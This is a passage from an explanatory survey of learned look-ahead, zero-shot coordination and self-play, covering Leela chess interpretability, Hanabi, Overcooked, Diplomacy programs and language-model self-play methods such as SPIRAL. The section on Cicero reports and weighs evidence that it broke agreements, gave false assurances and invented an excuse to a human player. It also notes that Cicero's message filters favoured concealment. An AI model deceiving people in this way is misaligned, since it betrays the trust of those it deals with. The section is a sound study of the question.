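Future moves can influence a choice without deciding it. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; substantially revised 2026) examined the same Leela network layer by layer.

Researchers have used a version of the *logit lens*, which sends an earlier layer's activations to the network's output stage as if the later layers had contributed nothing. This shows which move the network would choose at that depth, but the result can mislead if earlier layers store information in a form that the output stage was not trained to read.

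On the whole, later layers chose better moves. The researchers turned each layer's output into a separate player and held a tournament. The rating was 609 after the first layer, 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.)

Not every puzzle followed this pattern. In some, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move highest, but the final output ranked another move above it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call "forgotten", and found the same effect in several other Leela networks.

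#### A mate in two

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen sacrifice in which the queen captures on f1, next to the white king, with check. The table shows the probabilities that different layers gave to this move, to another capture with check, and to two retreats.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
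| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The winning move already has the highest probability after the first layer, which is too early to attribute to look-ahead. At that depth, nearly all the probability goes to the queen's four possible captures, so the network may only be favouring captures. The more interesting change comes at layer 12, where the probability of the capture on h2, which also gives check but loses, falls from 23% to 3%, while that of the winning capture rises to 88%. Layer 12 contains the head that carries information back from the third move.

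The last two layers then switch the network's choice to retreating the queen to c8. According to the current version of Stockfish, that move leaves Black losing by almost five pawns' worth of material.

The network's value estimate shows a similar gap. It gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning in the puzzle position and a 99.8% chance after the queen takes on f1. The network can therefore identify the win one move later, but its estimate does not account for that win when it has to choose the move.

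#### Look-ahead still works in these puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier study's tests to check whether look-ahead fails in forgotten puzzles and the intermediate layers find the right move by luck.

Look-ahead counted as present if patching the third move's landing square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By that standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 testable forgotten puzzles. Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In the mate in two, setting the single weight in the layer-12 head to zero reduced the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still supporting the move, although other influences outweighed it.

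The researchers also tested whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the single connection, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections instead. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

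This is good evidence that look-ahead produced many of the intermediate solutions, though not that it produced all of them. In more than half of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first with both connections cut. Sandmann and colleagues point out that information about the third move could have reached the first by other routes, but a simpler preference for forcing moves could also have been enough to produce the correct move.

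#### A preference for safe play

To find out what overrides the solution, the researchers measured how much each layer favours moves that change some feature of the position, such as the safety of the player's king. If layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, and the move changes the feature by $\Delta c_m$, the layer's preference is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

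For example, a layer might give 70% to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 30% to one that loses 20. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. The features again came from Stockfish 8. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games between chess programs, early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while later layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

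The researchers then tried to reverse this change. *Steering* adds a fixed set of numbers to a network's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. They found the direction that made the network put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and steered the opposite way at layer 13. They chose the feature, layer and strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, then applied the same setting to forgotten puzzles they had not used to make that choice. With steering, the network solved 71.7% of them.

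On the general set, steering raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, fixing 519 failures and causing 129 new ones. Steering in random directions helped much less. The published figures imply that about 450 of the network's roughly 1,140 original failures on this set were forgotten puzzles.

The recovery rate shows that a bias against risk contributes to the failures. Steering may do more than remove an override, though, because it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles usually reward aggressive play, so making the network more aggressive would improve its score even where the network had no hidden solution to uncover.

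The bias might also concern types of move rather than danger itself. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each Stockfish feature was associated with these types of move. The associations explained some of steering's success, but steering with the features for threats and for attacking the enemy king worked better than they predicted.

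Another experiment supports the idea of an override. Steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set but hardly changed the winning move's probability in the middle layers. About three-quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. Steering had mostly weakened the late reversal rather than helped the earlier layers find a better solution. The researchers have not identified the circuit that carries out the reversal.

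Removing the late layers would make the network much weaker. In the tournament, the full network is rated about 600 points above the layer-13 player, which corresponds to an expected score of 97% against it. Giving up a queen is a serious mistake in most positions, and the network seems to have learned a preference against it that is usually right but sometimes outweighs a correct calculation.

### Switching the search back on

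In normal use, Leela's search corrects nearly all of these mistakes. The table shows how often Leela played the winning first move in the forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions it could examine. The last column shows the results when the search took its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the final output.

| Positions examined | Final output | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead by search) | 0% | 43.7% |
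| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row is 0% because the researchers selected puzzles that the network got wrong. The rest of the column shows how quickly search helps. A low probability only delays when the search first tries a move. In the mate in two, the value estimate after the queen sacrifice is close to a certain win, while every other move leads to an almost certain loss.

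The override still makes the search take longer to reach moves that the final layer has downgraded. When limited to eight positions, the search fails to solve 46% of the forgotten puzzles using the final layer's output and 25% using layer 13's. In puzzles that the network solves without search, the final layer guides the search better, although layer 13 almost matches it by 32 positions.

Sandmann and colleagues showed that Leela's network did not learn to reject these sacrifices from the search results it is trained to match. They ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice. They probably never did, so the network applied the preference for safety it had learned from other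 positions.

### Planning in Sokoban

Learned look-ahead does not require self-play. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained only on Sokoban, a single-player game of pushing boxes onto marked squares, in which one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent had no built-in planning method, but they used probes to read its planned routes for itself and the boxes from its activations, and altering those activations changed what it did. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later described how a network of this kind builds and extends its plans, in more detail than anyone has managed for Leela.

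Sokoban has no opponent, so learning to look ahead probably depends more on whether a task penalises short-sighted moves than on who else is playing. But a plan in Sokoban doesn't have to account for another player's replies, and the evidence from Leela is weakest on how the network handles those replies.

Leela's network is strategic in computation in at least some sharp positions, because it represents its own later moves and its choice can depend on them. The forgotten puzzles show that this computation can run correctly without determining the move.

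## Play with unfamiliar partners

A chess program loses little by overestimating its opponent, since weaker play only makes winning easier. When two players share a score, overestimating a partner can ruin the result. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, a program expects the best reply and picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that earns 8 points if the partner replies well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

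A partner can also cause trouble just by doing things differently. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that a *convention*, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, is a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Keeping left on the narrow road described earlier is one example. Copies of a program share their conventions, so researchers test for mismatches by pairing programs from separate training runs, a method called *cross-play*. Playing well with a new partner from the first game is called *zero-shot coordination*.

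### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing.

A program that trains with a copy of itself might settle on the fourth lever, and the pair then scores 1 every time. A second training run might settle on the seventh. The nine levers that pay 1 differ only in position, so two separately trained programs match about one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both programs could identify from the payoffs, but programs trained by self-play avoid it because it pays less.

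*Other-play* changes the training partner. Before each practice game, the algorithm randomly relabels the nine equal levers for one of the copies, so that when one pulls the fourth lever, the other may pull the seventh. Suppose the policy chooses the 0.9 lever with probability $q$. Both copies choose it with probability $q^2$. Both choose among the other nine with probability $(1-q)^2$, and the relabelling makes those choices match one time in nine. The average score is therefore

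$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

The expected score is 0.11 when neither player ever chooses the 0.9 lever ($q = 0$) and 0.9 when both always do ($q = 1$), and no value of $q$ in between scores higher than 0.9. Favouring one of the nine equal levers doesn't help, because the relabelling scrambles that preference. Across 30 training runs, other-play learned to choose the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 both in training and with separately trained partners. Ordinary self-play scored 1 in training but failed with separately trained partners.

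The method needs a designer to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and it assumes the partner has learned in a similar way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the original proof of the method's optimality as informal. People may also use cues that are not reflected in the payoffs. If the levers stood in a row, two people might both pull the one on the left.

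### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns 20 points. The researchers trained agents by self-play in five kitchens. They also trained agents to play with a network that imitated recordings of people playing together. In the first tests, a second network, which imitated different recordings, stood in for a human partner.

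The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in, with which they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. The stand-in's poor play explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the stand-in itself scored far higher with it than the self-play agents did. The agents trained with the other human model came closer to that agent's score.

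Then 60 people played, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same in the other two, so the difference was smaller than in the simulated tests.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and would wait for soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually went round in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to accommodate these habits but the stand-in could not, which suggests that some of the self-play agents' score with people was due to the people's skill at adapting.

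The statistical evidence is not overwhelming. The researchers discarded 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.06$). The researchers thought it unlikely that the human model had helped only by exposing agents to more varied situations, but they suggested training one agent on many kitchens to test whether variety alone would be enough.

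### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to play cards in numerical order in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. A player can use a turn to give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, so giving them extra meanings helps the team. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that used "red" or "yellow" hints to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention that no person would immediately understand.

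Hu and colleagues used each of four methods to train 12 versions of SAD, a leading self-play program. Some versions also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable or safe to discard. For other-play, the researchers randomly relabelled the colours.

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
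| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have similar scores in the first column, but plain self-play lost almost 90% of its score with a new partner, even though that partner had learned the same game with the same method. Most of its skill at Hanabi was knowing what one particular partner meant. In one mismatched pair, a program hinted a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took this as an instruction to play the second.

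Other-play prevents private conventions that depend on a particular colour, but it doesn't prevent all private conventions. One program used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colours are relabelled.

The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play program and one with a published self-play program. With the other-play program, they averaged 15.75 points and lost 45% of games by making three mistakes. With the self-play program, they averaged 9.15 and lost 85% that way. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting weights. Good scores with such similar partners are therefore weak evidence that a program will play well with people. An earlier program, carefully written by hand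 for human partners, had averaged about 15, so learning had improved on it only slightly.

Using human data helped further. In a contest with 21 people, an agent called Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, four more than the previous champion, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduced test partners trained on human games and found that cooperating with them was still hard. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a team's score in Hanabi only weakly predicted how much the person liked the AI, and that seemingly irrational moves could put people off.

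### People need conventions too

Two people who had learned different hint systems would also do badly together at Hanabi. Serious players often agree on a system beforehand, such as the conventions of a community called H-Group. In an Overcooked experiment with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that participants followed a variety of conventions. A program's failure with a stranger therefore does not by itself show that it lacks strategy.

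People can often notice a mismatch with a partner and adjust, as they did when the Overcooked agents kept walking into them. Training a network only with its own copy does little to teach it this skill.

Varied training partners give an agent a reason to learn to play with unfamiliar ones. In *fictitious co-play*, researchers train a pool of self-play agents from different random starts, keep some half-trained versions as less skilled partners, and train a new agent to play with all of them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* presents CoMeDi, a method that searches for partners with different conventions. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, its agent was the only one of four to beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

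A pool of training partners can still omit something that matters to a person. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person tries to make tomato soup, but an agent trained by fictitious co-play keeps adding onions, which makes the soup worthless. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also say that partner diversity often falls short. They create variety by blocking off some of the game's situations, and report that the method also works with people.

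Jha and colleagues later tried the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained self-play agents on many kitchens and found that the agents cooperated well with people, as Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. However, varied environments did not always prevent private conventions. When two agents had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way coped with new locations but did worse with new partners.

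Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of variety. They trained a pool of agents on many kitchens, then trained a new agent with that pool, again on many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner. In the goal-meeting task with new locations and a new partner, it scored about twice as high as the agents trained on varied environments alone.

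In a trial with 73 people and two kitchens, the agent scored significantly higher than five others, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained on those kitchens, although four of the other five had. This is good evidence that self-play can produce transferable skill if training is varied enough. The prediction task contributed too, since removing it lowered cross-play scores.

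### Programs written by language models

Large language models offer another way to learn from human experience. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave a model the rules of a game and asked it to write a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. The model tested its program with copies of itself and revised the code, without access to programs from other runs.

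The table compares ordinary self-play with programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in six kitchens from a harder version of Overcooked.

| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: other runs | Claude's programs: own partner | Claude's programs: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 134 | 134 |
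| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 231 | 218 |

Both methods got feedback only from play with copies. Claude was also explicitly told to work well with unfamiliar partners and had a great deal of knowledge from human writing, so its separate runs had far more in common than networks starting from random weights. However, programs written by different companies' models also worked together. Memory of these kitchens is unlikely to explain the success, at least for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which couldn't name any of the six but still outperformed the earlier methods.

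The test-time kitchens require partners to establish a convention during the game. Good scores there suggest that the programs could adjust to each other, which a fixed private convention would not allow. But each partner was another program, so the scores do not show how well the programs would play with people.

### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Players often need an ally's unit to support an attack, and the support order must match the attack exactly, but in the "no-press" version they cannot talk. If a game ends in a draw, each player's share of the score is proportional to the square of their centre count. Equally good players average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%.

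In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. They then tested DORA in the full game by putting one program among six copies of another. One of its opponents, SearchBot, had learned from human games.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
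|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second training run of DORA | 7.5% |
| A second training run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when outnumbered by the other, so the results can't be explained by one simply being stronger. Even two runs of DORA were incompatible, so the cause was not just that human-like players make mistakes. The best explanation is that each group had its own conventions about whom to support and where. DORA did have some transferable skill, since it scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitated people.

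The two-player version used the same map and kinds of order, and self-play was enough there, where each player faced only an enemy. It was not enough when success depended on potential allies, and the equilibrium guarantee described earlier no longer applies in that case.

### Anchoring self-play to human play

Starting self-play from a network that imitates people helps, but the program drifts away from human conventions as it trains. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept it close by penalising the drift. Each player $i$ maximises

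$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates people, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the regularisation that stops policies from cycling, but here the reference policy also indicates which conventions people use.

If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, but the rarer move is worth 5 percentage points more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the policy chooses the rarer move about 15% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it does so 94% of the time. The policy can therefore depart from human habits despite the penalty if the gain is large enough.

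The program, Diplodocus, modelled the other players with a range of values of $\lambda$ but used a low value for its own moves. This let it predict human-like behaviour from others without copying their mistakes. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, one program played with six people in each game. One version of Diplodocus had an average score of 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and another averaged 26% and ranked third. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but it was clearly better than DORA at playing with people.

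Three experts judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Chirra and colleagues later applied a similar idea to Hanabi, pulling self-play towards a language model's program that followed written human conventions. The resulting agent outperformed earlier methods when paired with partners trained on human games.

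### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta developed for the full game with private messages, added language to this approach. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it worked:

1. A planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, using values learned through self-play anchored to human play.
2. It chose a move for Cicero and a likely, helpful move for the player it was talking to.
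3. A language model, trained on messages from human games, wrote a message to fit those moves.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would probably hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message. Self-play therefore taught it to evaluate moves, but its language came from people.

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, played 40 games in an online league. Players were not told when they faced an AI in a particular game. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These were fast games with five-minute negotiations, which the developers think helped to hide its mistakes.

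In a later test, people could reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) also reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 games. But each game had only two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places, about 59% of the total. If all players had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games. The result still suggests that Cicero was stronger than the human players, but by less than the 20 wins imply.

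### Whether Cicero kept its word

Cicero's developers wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this, along with a developer's statement that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They give several examples from its games:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone moved there, and later told Germany that England believed this and they were ready to attack.
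- It agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed that Germany attack England.
- Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero plainly broke agreements and made false statements, but whether its promises were false when it made them remains in dispute. The developers tied each message to Cicero's planned move for the current turn, but the plan could change after the next message, so Cicero could break a promise that was honest when made.

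Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, because the agreement with Germany came first. This is a strong objection, but the paper on Cicero suggests another possibility. Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current turn. The later moves on which messages were based came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about a later turn might not have reflected any plan of Cicero's. The language model also made mistakes. Experts judged about 7% of its unfiltered messages inconsistent with Cicero's plan, and in a separate test the relevant filter caught only 65% of such messages.

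Other parts of the design favoured concealment. One filter blocked messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. If Cicero planned to attack England, the filter would tend to block a warning that would let England defend itself, but allow a harmless-looking message. Cicero could therefore gain an advantage by misleading people, even though nobody had programmed it to lie.

Cicero did not model how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of the game. That counts against the view that it made a long-term plan to win England's trust and then betray England. But Cicero still gave England a false assurance that helped Cicero, and whether that counts as deception depends on the definition.

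## Language models trained by self-play

Cicero learned its language from people's messages, but more recent methods train the language model itself through self-play. The model reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and then writes its move. If it wins, the training makes both the reasoning and the move more likely.

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of human writing, so unlike Pluribus, it has been trained on text about bluffing before it plays its first hand. When it bluffs, self-play may only have strengthened an existing tendency. But its written reasoning gives researchers a kind of evidence that they can't get from a chess network, and they can also test whether playing games improves its performance on other tasks, such as mathematics.

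The first attempts date from 2024. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) introduced SPAG, in which one model played both attacker and defender in a word game. SPAG collected a batch of games from a frozen copy of the model and trained the model on them, because generating fresh games throughout training required too much computation. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports that, in a bargaining game with a strictly competitive reward, the model learned to reach valid agreements with itself more often, but its strategies worked badly with GPT-4.

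### How SPIRAL works

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, generated new games throughout training. They used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources that each values differently. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a game, and one model plays both sides. An instruction at the start of each turn tells it which role it has.
2. The model writes its reasoning and a move. The game software extracts the move and updates the game.
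3. At the end, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Nothing earlier in the game earns a reward.
4. The program compares each result with a baseline, which is a running average of past results for that role in that game.
5. If the result beat the baseline, every piece of text the model wrote in that role becomes more likely. If it fell short, the text becomes less likely.

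For game $G$, role $p$ and result $R_p$, the baseline $b_{G,p}$ and the size of the adjustment $A$ are

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A = R_p - b_{G,p},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes.

The separate baselines matter because many games favour one side. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as +0.6 for the first and +1.4 for the second. With a single baseline of zero, both wins would count as +1, and training would reinforce much of what the first player wrote only because it had moved first.

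When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to just a move, such as "bet". Its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, whereas with the baselines it rose from 40% to 47%.

### Gains outside the games

The researchers tested five models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 records of play by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights, and "Base" means it has not been trained to follow instructions.

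| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

These gains came from games that contain no mathematics questions. Hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, hardly benefited from having learned to build forts when they had to build a shelter around something else.

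But the gains are large only for the base models. The last two models, which had already had further training, improved by 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points. Qwen3-4B-Base also played so badly at first that it won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash than a program choosing moves at random. The instruction-trained version of the model, with no self-play, averaged 57.6% against Gemini across six games, compared with 59.5% for the model trained by self-play on all three games. Any reasonable further training might therefore have given the base model much of the same improvement.

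Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games did. Kuhn poker is so simple that the model can't have acquired much strategic depth from it. More likely, it practised working through cases and calculating averages in writing. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for such patterns, and it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. These similar percentages are consistent with the habit carrying over from the games to mathematics, but they don't show that the games caused it.

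### Testing the explanation

The imitation runs rule out the simple explanation that the models only needed to see examples of good play. Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never improved. Training against random moves collapsed. Training against a fixed model, either Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. The researchers conclude that continued gains depend on an improving opponent.

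Part of their evidence for this is weak. The self-play model won 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 updates earlier, which they take as a sign that the challenge rose steadily. But a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its earlier self. The test scores are better evidence that it improved.

Longer answers are probably not the explanation either, at least within the games, because responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters with the separate baselines. A stricter check would compare the models on the mathematics tests while holding answer length equal.

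Another worry is that almost any reward might help, by making the model's existing useful habits more common. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tests this for training on logical proofs rather than self-play. The model's average score on other tests changed by −1.33 points when the reward was random and by −0.03 points when it depended only on the answer's format, so rewards unrelated to correctness did not help in that case. The random opponent in SPIRAL is not quite the same control, because good moves still won more often than bad ones.

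Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write 26 new two-player games, checked them automatically, and added the three games from SPIRAL. Models first imitated Qwen3-32B's play against itself and then trained by self-play. Other copies of the models served as a control and imitated the same amount of Qwen3-32B's work on ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics. The table gives average scores on 13 tests.

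| Model | Untrained | Imitation: ordinary problems | Imitation: SPIRAL's games | …then self-play | Imitation: all 29 games | …then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

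Games are a good source of training data, but ordinary problems can work nearly as well or better. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 15.3 points from ordinary problems and 17.0 from imitating all the games, while the Mistral model did much better with ordinary problems. Surprisingly, the games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score to 45.7, compared with 40.6 for the ordinary problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new betting and negotiation games require arithmetic.

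The written reasoning in the training examples was essential. When the researchers deleted it but kept the games and moves, all four models scored far below their untrained versions, and Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8.

Self-play added little once a model had learned by imitation. SPIRAL's method added between 0.2 and 1.9 points. It was unstable on the larger set of games, where its best version usually came within the first 40 updates. Li and colleagues' own method, which estimates each baseline partly from similar games, added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. These comparisons cover only reinforcement learning on games, so they don't show whether the same amount on ordinary problems would have added as much.

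The transfer is real, but there is no good evidence that it depends on having an opponent. *Stratagem* (2026) makes a related criticism of SPIRAL, that a reward for winning doesn't distinguish a trick that works only in one game from a method that would also help elsewhere. Stratagem therefore gives extra weight to games whose reasoning looks transferable.

### MARSHAL and teams of models

Training with an opponent or partner should matter more when the test also involves one. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model that already wrote out its reasoning, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. It learned from the results of its games, plus small rewards for valid moves and short responses. They then tested it on seven sets of mathematics and general questions, both alone and in teams, using a debate system in which models argue for different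 answers and AutoGen, in which they work together.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL, all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.7% | 63.8% | 62.8% |
| Debate | 72.5% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| AutoGen | 79.1% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Working alone, MARSHAL did slightly worse than SPIRAL, but it did better in both kinds of team, as we would expect if it had learned something about dealing with others. But the differences are small. The paper's most striking figure, a gain of 10 points on a mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30. The model trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game, and the one trained only on poker, a competitive game, had the same average in the cooperative system, 81.5%, although Yuan and colleagues write that training on cooperative games helps most there.

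Training also improved play in games the model had not practised, by up to 28.7% in Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker. As in SPIRAL, training against a fixed opponent produced narrower skills. A model trained against a fixed expert at tic-tac-toe played tic-tac-toe better than the self-play model but was worse at Connect Four. One trained against a fixed expert at Kuhn poker scored exactly zero in all five other games. It may have stopped producing legal moves in them, which would be a more basic failure than overfitting to one opponent's strategy.

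Another 2026 method, SPRL, addresses games whose payoffs vary widely from one play to the next. It uses the payoffs from self-play to shape the reward and keep training stable, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### Models that set their own problems

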